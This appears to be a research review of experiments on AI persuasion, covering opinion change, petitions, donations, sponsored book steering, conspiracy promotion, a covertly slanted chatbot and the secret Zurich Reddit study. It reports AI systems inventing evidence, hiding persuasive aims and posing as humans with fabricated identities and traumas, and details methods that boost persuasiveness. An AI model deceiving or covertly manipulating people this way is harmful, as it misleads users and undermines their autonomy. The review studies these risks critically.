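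The researchers suspected that longer messages worked because they contained more facts, or at least more statements that sounded like facts. They used an automated system to count the checkable claims in each conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37, compared with about 12 for the restricted AI. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. Restricting the AI lowered ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned by about 12 points each on a 0–100 scale, roughly twice the drop in ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation or felt understood.

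The number of claims also predicted persuasion across the 13 human and AI groups in the first two experiments, accounting for 89% of the variation between them. It did about as well among the human groups alone. It was a better predictor than the number of words. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, no significant difference in persuasion remained between people and the unrestricted AI.

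This is good evidence that the volume of information matters, but it does not establish the cause. The researchers randomly assigned the restriction, not the number of claims, and a persuader who makes many claims may differ in other ways from one who makes few. The debaters' results also don't fully fit the theory. Coaching led them to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total between four and five, but they were as persuasive as the restricted AI, which made 12. Each of the debaters' claims must have been more persuasive, or they must have persuaded people in some way that counting claims does not measure.

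It is also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its contents. Whether this is rational persuasion depends on which explanation is right, and Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data.

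Other explanations had less support. Human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

Liu and colleagues suggested that their AI won partly by sounding certain. It used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely", and these words were associated with greater success. In the contest with the debaters, however, the AI used fewer such words than people did, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. Confident wording may matter more in a quiz, where someone must choose between two answers based on a few sentences from a stranger, than in a 15-minute argument about policy.

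### Training and instructions count for more than size

The instruction to use facts came from an earlier and much larger experiment. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK, across 707 political issues. It included no human persuaders. It aimed to find out what makes one AI more persuasive than another, and so who might be able to build a very persuasive one.

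Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a rise of 1.59 points in its effect on opinions. But two versions of GPT-4o were 3.5 points apart, even though they were the same size and differed only in the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. That gap is larger than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

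They also trained models specifically to persuade, using two methods. Training a model to imitate the most successful conversations from an earlier stage of the study made no clear difference. The other method used a second model, called a reward model, trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would work best.

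This raised the effect of the openly available models by 2.3 points, from 7.3. It made a small model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The companies' own leading models gained only 0.6 points. Someone who wants a persuasive AI therefore does not need access to the largest models or a way around their safeguards.

The instructions given to the AI also made a difference. The researchers tested eight, including ones to tell stories, appeal to moral values, and ask open questions as a canvasser would. An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, producing an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and the canvassing approach did worse than the simple instruction. Adapting arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

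The benefit of asking for facts may depend on the model. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction and found no overall gain. It reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points and made little difference to the other three models in that experiment. The researchers do not dispute that facts can persuade, but their result suggests that telling a model to concentrate on facts is not a reliable way to make it as persuasive as possible. A test that uses only this instruction could therefore underestimate how persuasive some models can be.

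The *Science* study also found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the figure was 52%. This may partly explain why the early comparisons with people, most of which used single messages, found so little difference. A person writing a single message can take their time, so the AI's speed gives it no advantage.

### Do false claims persuade as well as true ones?

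More persuasive AI was often less accurate. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with an AI system that could search the web, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use facts. The researchers estimated that a combination of model, training and instructions chosen to persuade as much as possible would have an effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate, compared with an average of 9.4 points and 16% across everything they tested.

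The AI's false claims seem to be a by-product of how many claims it made, rather than the reason it persuaded people. A model that produces 25 claims in a few minutes probably runs out of good ones before it finishes. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims also had no extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

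False claims didn't appear to hurt the persuader. In the contest with the debaters, true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Participants had a few minutes and no easy way to check dozens of statements.

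Someone can defend a true conclusion with bad facts, so it is a separate question whether false conclusions are as easy to argue for as true ones. In the quiz run by Liu and colleagues, Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points when it argued for wrong answers and raised it by 12.2 when it argued for right ones. People already got 70% of the questions right on their own, which left much less room for accuracy to rise than to fall. Relative to that room, the truth had some advantage, since Claude closed about 40% of the gap between 70% and a perfect score but removed only about a fifth of the correct answers people would otherwise have given.

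Jones and colleagues chose harder questions, on which people did no better than chance. They found an advantage for true answers only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. Knowing something about the subject beforehand seems to protect people from false arguments.

Conspiracy theories are a tougher test, because the false conclusion contradicts a lot of public evidence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. An AI then argued for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

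In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 0–100 scale when the AI promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it, and the difference in size could have been due to chance. The standard version, with safeguards, produced almost the same results and tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

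There were some signs that the truth had an advantage. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. False beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the AI had promoted a theory, a second conversation corrected its false statements, and belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came immediately and told people that the AI had misled them, while people who encounter a persuasive falsehood in ordinary life may never be corrected.

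The third experiment added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief in the theories rose by only 4.6 points when the AI promoted them, while arguing against them still worked about as well as before. In about 15% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Even when it complied, it was less effective. It still persuaded some people by selecting true facts and leaving out the context that would have made them harmless. A system that checks each claim separately would find few problems in such a conversation.

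Newer models varied widely in the fourth experiment, in which the researchers allowed them to invent evidence. The belief figures show how much belief changed after the AI was told to argue for or against the theory.

| Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to argue against it | False claims when told to promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
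| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | Also reduced belief | 4% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theories and argued against them, so belief in them fell. This is some evidence of how willing the model is to mislead people, but not of how well it could do so if someone removed its safeguards. Claude promoted the theories most effectively, even though the proportion of its claims that were false was about half that of Grok or Gemini, which again suggests that lying more does not make a model more persuasive.

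Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it, though nobody published the posts. The share of people who would publicly post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after the AI argued against it, but rose by less than nine points after Claude or Grok promoted it, and that rise could have been due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they tell a researcher they believe.

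All the participants had chosen a theory they were unsure about, which made them easier to sway in either direction than committed believers or firm sceptics. The experiments show that an AI can push undecided people about as far towards a false belief as towards a true one, if it does not refuse and nobody corrects it.

### What "more persuasive than experts" covers

The AI and the human experts competed in text conversations with strangers, under conditions that favoured the AI's main strength. The software blocked copying and pasting to stop people from using AI-generated answers, but this also stopped debaters from pasting in paragraphs they had prepared themselves. Human persuaders also could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of ready-made arguments might close some of the gap.

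Nobody can say 300 words in a second, or take them in by ear, so the restricted AI's tie with the coached debaters suggests that its advantage might shrink in a spoken conversation. Speech also conveys tone, rapport and the speaker's standing, which the experiment did not test, so people may do better face to face. Hackenburg and colleagues mention earlier research that gives some reason to doubt this. Political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and attentive listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

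Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might also have been more persuasive than the debaters and fundraisers. A friend or family doctor has an advantage over any stranger because the other person already trusts them. The experiments don't show whether an AI could build comparable trust through months of regular use.

The participants had all agreed to take part and earned about £12 an hour. Six replies from the unrestricted AI came to roughly 1,750 words, a lot to read about a policy you may not care about. Participants could leave after two exchanges, but people who sign up for paid surveys and stay to the end may be more willing than most to listen to a stranger's case. However, the AI's lead held in people's first session and in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, so it does not seem to depend on one unusual kind of participant.

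The researchers measured persuasion with a rating that participants gave right after the conversation. The AI also raised more money than the canvassers in a separate contest over small donations. But most of its effect on political opinions had faded when the researchers asked again months later.

Within these limits the result is strong, because the human persuaders had money at stake, time to prepare and, in the last round, a chance to study the AI that had beaten them. Even when its messages were restricted to human length and speed, the AI matched the best of them. An AI that only matches champion debaters may still be enough for an organisation that wants to hold thousands of text conversations at once, since there are few such debaters to hire.

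## Do changed opinions lead to action, and do they last?

An organisation that pays for thousands of text conversations usually wants to change what people do, not only how they answer a survey. A charity wants donations, a campaign wants votes weeks later, and a fraudster wants a transfer before the victim reconsiders. Most persuasion experiments end with a rating participants give within minutes of the conversation. In a few, researchers have also asked participants to act or contacted them again months later.

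### Signing a real petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, published by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues in April 2026, reports the largest test of whether AI can persuade people to act. In two experiments, 14,779 UK adults talked to an AI for an average of seven minutes. For most of them, the AI had been told to get them to sign a petition without revealing this aim. The petitions were real and came from charities and campaign groups, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs on farms. The control group discussed a neutral subject, such as recycling.

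Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they wanted to sign. Anyone who said yes had to enter their full name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation, and press a button. People could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only completed signatures.

The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second experiment used newer models, prompts designed to get people to act, and two new petitions out of eight, so it is unclear which change caused the larger increase. The researchers also reviewed earlier experiments on petition signing. The effects in their own experiments were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, though the earlier results varied a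 lot.

The AI had less effect on actions that took money or effort. In the first experiment, people could give the organisation part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and the persuasive AI increased the average gift by 8p. People could also raise money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click. The AI added 2.3 clicks, but this effect was no longer clear when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

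### The prompt that changed most minds got the fewest signatures

The researchers also asked people to rate their support for the petition on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation. On average, the AI increased both support and signatures. But the versions of the AI that increased support the most did not get the most signatures.

The first experiment had 15 versions, combining each of five models with three kinds of prompt. The researchers checked whether the versions that changed support more also changed signing more. The correlation was 0.05. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

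One prompt told the AI to supply facts and evidence about the issue, the strategy that had worked best on opinions in the 2025 *Science* study. In the first experiment, this prompt raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other prompts, but the effects on signing were almost the same (12 and 13 points). In the second experiment, it was the most effective strategy for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan exactly when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. Signing rose most, by 23.7 points, when the AI could choose freely among all the strategies.

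In the first experiment, the versions of the AI that people reported learning more from also changed their opinions more, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between reported learning and signing was −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The researchers think this reflects a difference between persuading people and mobilising them. Support rose mainly among people who had not already backed the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who had. Someone who already wants more protection for trees may learn nothing from facts about woodland, but she may never have got round to signing anything. A chatbot can get her signature by asking her to sign now, without changing her opinion. The researchers checked whether supporters' ratings had been too close to the top of the scale to rise, but this did not explain the pattern.

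The correlations are weak evidence because each compares only a few versions of the AI, even with thousands of participants. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.47 to 0.55 for the correlation across 15 versions, and −0.60 to 0.79 for the one across eight. The first experiment therefore rules out a very strong link between changing opinions and getting signatures but not a moderate one, and the second rules out very little.

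The strategies' effects on signing also varied little, ranging from 16.2 to 23.7 points across all eight in the second experiment. With about 1,000 people per strategy, chance could move each estimate by two or three points, enough to hide a real correlation. The finding about the fact-based prompt is more reliable than the correlations because it comes from directly comparing large groups of people, although that prompt did clearly worse on signatures only in the second experiment.

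The correlations also compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign than those who did not.

### Pennies for Save the Children

The last of Hackenburg and colleagues' contests between AI and human experts involved real money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, the same fundraising firm as before, which had collected £824,297 for the charity Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each held text conversations with members of an online panel, who could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. In the petition study, the prompt that got the fewest signatures had focused on the issue itself rather than the results of acting.

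Compared with a neutral chat, Claude increased donations by 21.3 percentage points of the £1 bonus, or about 21p per person, and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 points, or about 7p. Claude persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. The claim that AI was three times as effective is uncertain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points. The 14.7-point gap between Claude and the canvassers is more certain, with a confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1.

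The donations were only pennies, taken from a bonus the researchers had just given participants, and nobody had to enter a card number or commit to a monthly payment. By contrast, AppcoUK's earlier donors had given an average of about £36.50 each. The stakes were equally low for both sides, so the contest is still a fair test of who can get more small donations in a text chat. But a person may give 30p to be nice or to end a slightly awkward request, and neither motive would do much to get them to give £36. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the result may not apply to large or recurring donations.

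### Steering shoppers

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested AI's influence on an everyday choice. They asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books in the US to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

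Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others asked a chatbot for recommendations. The last column of the table shows how well people could identify the promoted books afterwards, measured as the average share of their guesses that were correct. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
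| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no clear difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade did. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% when people saw warnings and labels could have been due to chance. The chatbots praised the sponsored books and played down the others by adding caveats or describing them flatly. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot played down the others more, although the researchers did not vary this tactic at random.

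To measure how much people wanted their books, the researchers offered to swap each book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of genuine conviction, because people steered by the chatbot valued their choice as much as anyone else did. But most people in every group took the dollar. The chatbot changed which book people picked without making them want it more than search users wanted theirs. When the researchers revealed which books the system had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the three groups that had used a persuasive chatbot.

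This is a large effect on behaviour, but the choice was easy to influence. The chatbot recommended books that matched what people had asked for, so a reader who wanted a thriller could accept a sponsored thriller and lose almost nothing. Few people have a prior opinion about an unfamiliar novel, and nobody was arguing for the other books. A voter who is asked to change parties usually has an opinion and friends who share it. The experiment is better evidence about influence over people who have asked an AI for advice and have no strong preference.

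### How long the effects last

The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from a study of conspiracy beliefs, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons for about eight minutes. In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more on a 0–100 scale than it did in the control group. The researchers asked again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. About 14% of participants did not come back, but the fall would still have been 12.7 points if all of them had returned to their original belief.

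Those figures come from the original analysis, which contained mistakes. In 2026, *Science*, which published the study, issued Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. In it, Phelan writes that the paper and the analysis used different rules for excluding participants, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September. The sample for the first experiment shrank from 774 people to 748, and they still report a drop in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

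Changes in political opinions have not lasted as well. In their 2025 *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after they talked to GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

The longest follow-up comes from the contests with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, 2,782 of the people whom AI or humans had tried to persuade rated the same UK policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. AI was still ahead, but only by 1.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues had not registered a plan for this follow-up in advance, although they used the same statistical models as before.

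Participants in the donation contest received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the first. Neither the conversation with Claude nor the one with a canvasser had a detectable effect on how much they gave this time.

| Subject | Time since conversation | What remained of AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 2 months | No significant decline |
| UK political issues (*Science* study) | 1 month | 36–42% |
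| UK policies (expert contests) | 5–10 months | About 14% |
| Donations to Save the Children | About 4.5 months | Nothing detectable |

These studies used different models, topics and participants, so their results do not form a single curve of decline. Costello and colleagues suggest that their effect lasted because people had thought carefully about the evidence. The topic may also matter. A person who learns that the main evidence for a conspiracy theory is wrong may never hear a good reply, whereas anyone who follows the news will keep hearing both sides of an argument about taxes or immigration. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects that lasted about two weeks, but it adds little evidence because only 47 people completed the follow-up.

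How much the decline matters depends on what the persuader wants. A campaign that talks to voters ten months before an election would lose most of its effect by polling day unless it talked to them again. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or build on it. The decline matters less to a petition organiser or a fraudster, because a signature or a bank transfer still counts after the person's enthusiasm has gone.

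### Are participants just being polite?

Some of the immediate effect may come from participants guessing what the researchers hope for and answering accordingly (a demand effect), rather than from persuasion. Someone who has spent ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for higher fuel taxes can guess which way the next rating should go. A control group that chats about recycling does not solve this problem, because its members get no hint of the expected answer.

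Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as politeness. A person who raised a rating in October to be agreeable has little reason to do it again the following September, when no chatbot has just been arguing with them. This is a good argument, but it covers only the part of the effect that lasted. Of AI's 12.9 points, 11 had disappeared by the follow-up. Those 11 points could have been real changes of opinion that faded, polite answers, or some of each. A follow-up after a day or two would help separate these, since politeness should wear off almost at once and a real change of opinion should take longer to fade.

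The conspiracy study is stronger evidence on this point because its effect barely shrank in two months, though people might have remembered their earlier answer and repeated it to seem consistent. That explanation is less likely for *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, in which an AI argued with people who held conspiracy theories about an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. After a second attempt two months later, those people were half as likely as the control group to believe conspiracy theories about the new event, and they had no earlier answer about it to repeat.

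People may also go along with a chatbot because they assume an AI must be neutral or well informed. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested this with 955 people, some of whom thought they were talking to a human expert. This group's beliefs changed about as much as those of participants who knew they were talking to an AI. The result is evidence against deference to AI as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out politeness, since people can be just as polite to a human expert.

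Actions are harder to fake than ratings, but participants can still fake them. In the petition study, the chatbot tried to get people to sign, so a cooperative participant knew what to do. Signing meant giving a name and email address to a campaign group, which is more of a commitment than moving a slider, but some people may have done it to be helpful.

The shopping experiment is the least vulnerable to this problem. Only 22% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias in its recommendations, so most of the others probably did not know there was a preferred answer.

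### What an opinion score says about behaviour

If an AI changes opinions in a controlled experiment, it can probably also get some people to do something easy. The petition study found both effects on average. In the comparison with professional canvassers, Claude raised more money and AI changed more opinions. However, the AI had different instructions when raising money and when changing opinions, so this does not show that the most convincing version of an AI is also the best fundraiser.

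How much a conversation changes people's opinions is a poor guide to how much it changes their actions. In the second petition experiment, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations on average, while signing rose by 19.7 percentage points. The same conversations raised the share of people who directed a 25p donation to the organisation by 6.1 percentage points, so no single conversion rate from opinion to action would have predicted both results.

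A low opinion score is even less informative. Some of the eight strategies in the petition study had no significant effect on support, and the weakest raised it by 0.02 standard deviations, yet every strategy raised signing by at least 16 points. A developer that measured only opinions when testing one of those strategies could have concluded that the model had almost no influence, when it was good at getting people to act on views they already held.

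Opinions can also change without much change in action. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, AI made people believe conspiracy theories more strongly but had little effect on what they were willing to post about them. A developer that wants to know whether a model can get people to sign, pay or post therefore has to measure that action directly. The actions researchers have measured so far require little of people, and it is not clear that a model that can get someone to give a signature or 21p could also get them to hand over their savings or break a rule at work.

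## What do experiments outside the survey setting find?

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion relies on captive attention, which they call "enforced exposure". In ordinary life, people choose what to ask a chatbot about and can scroll past a stranger's comment. Two experiments have come closer to those conditions. One gave people a slanted chatbot for eight weeks of everyday use, and the other posted AI-written comments on a public forum whose users did not know about the experiment.

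### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

Kalla registered his plans for the eight-week experiment in advance and published it in November 2026. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot he had built for the study. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, this chatbot argued against the user's initial view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group did too, but afterwards had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

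The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (about 1 percentage point on a two-option question), and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 (about 21 points).

Chance cannot explain a gap of that size. If the three groups were about equally large, each had roughly 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between two of them has a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's opening views would make that margin smaller. On this rough calculation, the covert effect could be zero or as high as 0.12, which is still far below 0.36.

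It is harder to say why the covert effect was so small, because that depends on how often people talked to the chatbot about the policy. Suppose that only one user in eleven ever raised the subject, and that the hidden argument then worked as well as the open conversation. The average effect across all users would be 0.033 standard deviations, almost exactly what Kalla found, because the other ten users in eleven never encountered an argument. The average could also be the same if everyone raised the subject several times and the chatbot's remarks barely affected their views.

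These explanations predict different results on other subjects. If people had little exposure, the same chatbot might have much more influence on a subject they ask about every day, such as an election in its final week. If each exposure had little effect, the chatbot would probably have little influence on any subject.

Conversation logs could help separate the two. The slanted chatbot should behave like the unmodified one until the policy comes up, so the people who raise the policy should be similar in both groups. Comparing only those people's later opinions would show how much the hidden arguments moved someone who encountered them.

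Concealment alone probably doesn't explain the weak result, because the AI in the petition experiments also hid its aim and still got many more people to sign. But that AI had a person's full attention for several minutes, while Kalla's chatbot had to wait for an opening in a conversation the user had started for another purpose.

Fading may account for part of the gap. The effect of an argument read in the second week had six weeks to wear off before the experiment ended, while the open conversation came last. In the 2025 *Science* study, well under half of the immediate effect on political opinions remained after a month. Fading at that rate could reduce a large effect to a moderate one, but it would not produce a tenfold difference unless the dose was also small or the arguments were weak.

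### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

For one kind of threat, the experiment is good evidence for Kalla's conclusion that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. If the owner of a popular chatbot secretly instructed it to argue for a policy whenever users mentioned that policy, the effect would probably be far below the 21-point figure.

The conclusion covers more than the experiment tested, though. Kalla's chatbot argued about only one economic policy, and the effect of AI persuasion varies by topic even when researchers guarantee people's attention. A company could slant answers on crime, schools, taxes and the candidates at the same time, and nobody knows whether the small shifts would add up. The experiment also doesn't cover years of use, or a chatbot that people have come to depend on. Participants who kept using their usual assistant as well would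 have had fewer conversations in which Kalla's chatbot could influence them.

Some people will also choose to have openly persuasive conversations. A voter may ask a chatbot to make the case for a policy, or answer a campaign's text message and end up debating an AI. The lab result may be a reasonable guide to the effect on such people, provided they resemble the experiment's participants and stay in the conversation as long, but it is a bad guide to the effect on the population as a whole. Kalla's experiment shows how much the two effects can differ, but it doesn't show that the survey figure is wrong for people who choose to take part.

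The distinction also matters for a broader argument that Tadepalli made a week before Kalla's results appeared. Tadepalli treats persuasion as a rare chance to check whether AI progress on measurable tasks extends to "fuzzy" ones that are hard to evaluate, and takes the lack of visible persuasion in the real world as a sign that it doesn't. But in Kalla's experiment, AI had a large effect when it had a whole conversation to persuade people, and almost none when it had to fit persuasion in around whatever else they were doing. It seems to have lacked opportunity more than ability. A human canvasser wouldn't persuade many people either if she could speak only when they mentioned her subject first. Tadepalli could answer that real persuasion includes finding an audience and that current models are bad at this, but Kalla did not ask his chatbot to find one.

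An effect of one percentage point, if real, could matter. It is about as large as the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice, and slanting a chatbot that people already use costs very little. However, Kalla's chatbot argued against each user's own view, so it pushed users in both directions. An owner who wanted to help one side would gain only from users not already on that side, so the overall result would change by less than one point.

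### The secret experiment on Reddit

A University of Zurich team ran an experiment much further from the survey setting, without the consent of the people it studied. Between November 2024 and March 2025, it used 34 AI accounts, presented as ordinary users, to reply to people who had posted an opinion on r/ChangeMyView. OpenAI took the posts for its argument ratings from the same forum.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, describe how the system worked. For each post it produced 16 possible replies, and a language model picked the best in a knockout contest. The system then posted the winner after a random delay. The team compared three ways of writing the replies:

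- generic replies by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B;
- personalised replies by the same models, which also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, made by other models from the person's earlier posts;
- replies by a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on comments that had changed someone's mind on the forum.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary of the experiment, claims that the AI-written comments changed minds three to six times as often as human users' comments, as measured by deltas, the forum's mark of a changed view. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, public reports gave totals of 6 to 12 deltas per account. The accounts posted an average of about 46 comments each, so most comments received no delta.

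The comparison with human users favors the AI. Each reply it posted was the best of 16 candidates. Few people answering a stranger would do the same, and many comments on an open forum are quick remarks by people with little wish to persuade. The AI was also allowed to lie. It was instructed not to prioritize ethical considerations, and its accounts claimed professions, racial and religious identities, and personal traumas. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what an unscrupulous operator could achieve than of whether AI argues better than a truthful person who tries equally hard.

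The team told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Users had spent months debating with invented trauma survivors and professionals, and the team had used some users' posting histories, without their knowledge, to look for clues about their ethnicity and politics. Reddit's chief legal officer called the team's actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the study's principal investigator received a formal warning, and the team's preprint was taken down.

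Reddit then allowed the moderators to release the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them, from 33 accounts, and recorded the persuasion tactics used in each one.

| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagrees with the poster or corrects them | 93% |
| Cites an outside source, such as a law or a report | 75% |
| Concedes a point or partly agrees | 73% |
| Claims personal experience | 65% |
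| Refers to a social group or someone's background | 46% |
| Claims an identity or profession for the writer | 43% |
| Claims formal qualifications | 4% |

In one comment, the AI writes "I work in tech" and claims to have met construction workers who explain social issues better than most political analysts. Because an AI wrote the comments, every claim of personal experience in them was false. If Jaidka and Ahmed's labels are right, about two-thirds of the comments deceived readers in this way, in addition to hiding that an AI had written them. Most survey experiments exclude this kind of deception for ethical reasons.

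Jaidka and Ahmed also compared the comments with human counter-arguments from the same forum. The AI appealed to authority more often, was more adversarial, and relied more on outside sources and less on experience than people did. This resembles the fact-heavy style that changed opinions most in the 2025 *Science* study. But Jaidka and Ahmed did not test which comments earned deltas, so their analysis cannot show whether the sources, the invented experiences or neither changed people's minds. The released data also don't record which model wrote each comment or whether the model used a profile of the poster.

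Some of the labels are broad. The figure for references to social groups includes a comment that mentions teenagers in a discussion about teenagers, and another that mentions Europeans in a discussion about Europe. It therefore does not measure how often the accounts used their guesses about a particular reader.

The experiment avoids captive attention because nobody paid the forum's users to read the comments or asked them to stay in the conversation. But r/ChangeMyView is unusual because people who post there want counter-arguments and expect to read long replies from strangers. Its customs also encourage people to acknowledge publicly, without embarrassment, that they have changed their minds. A delta takes almost no effort to give and can reflect anything from a small concession to a complete change of opinion. The same comment under a news story would reach people who had not asked for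 an argument, many of whom would not finish reading it.

The results from Reddit and from Kalla's experiment are compatible because the Reddit users had asked to have their minds changed about a subject they chose, while Kalla's participants had asked a chatbot for something else. Neither experiment tested the case that matters to most campaigns, an uninvited message that is openly about politics.

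### Political phone calls from an AI

In late 2026 the journal *PNAS* published an experiment in which an AI phoned about 4,300 American adults to talk about politics. Researchers recruited the participants, told them beforehand that they would be dealing with an AI, and measured their opinions before and after the call, as in any opinion-shift study. This was not a field test of campaign calls, which would phone people who had not agreed to take part and would count those who didn't answer or hung up after ten seconds.

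*The Sound of Persuasion*, a summary from the researchers' laboratory at Brigham Young University, says they wanted to learn why earlier studies had found men more persuasive than women in politics. The sound of a human speaker's voice is hard to separate from what the person says. An AI can follow the same instructions in a male-sounding or female-sounding voice, so the researchers assigned the voices at random.

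*Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Век, gives further details of the calls, which lasted two to three minutes and dealt with either defence spending or help for the poor. GPT-4o, speaking in one of 14 synthetic voices, asked for the person's opinion and then gave several arguments for the opposite one. On average, opinions moved towards the AI's position, and more so on defence than on help for the poor. Women changed their answers more than men did, though this correlation may have a cause other than gender.

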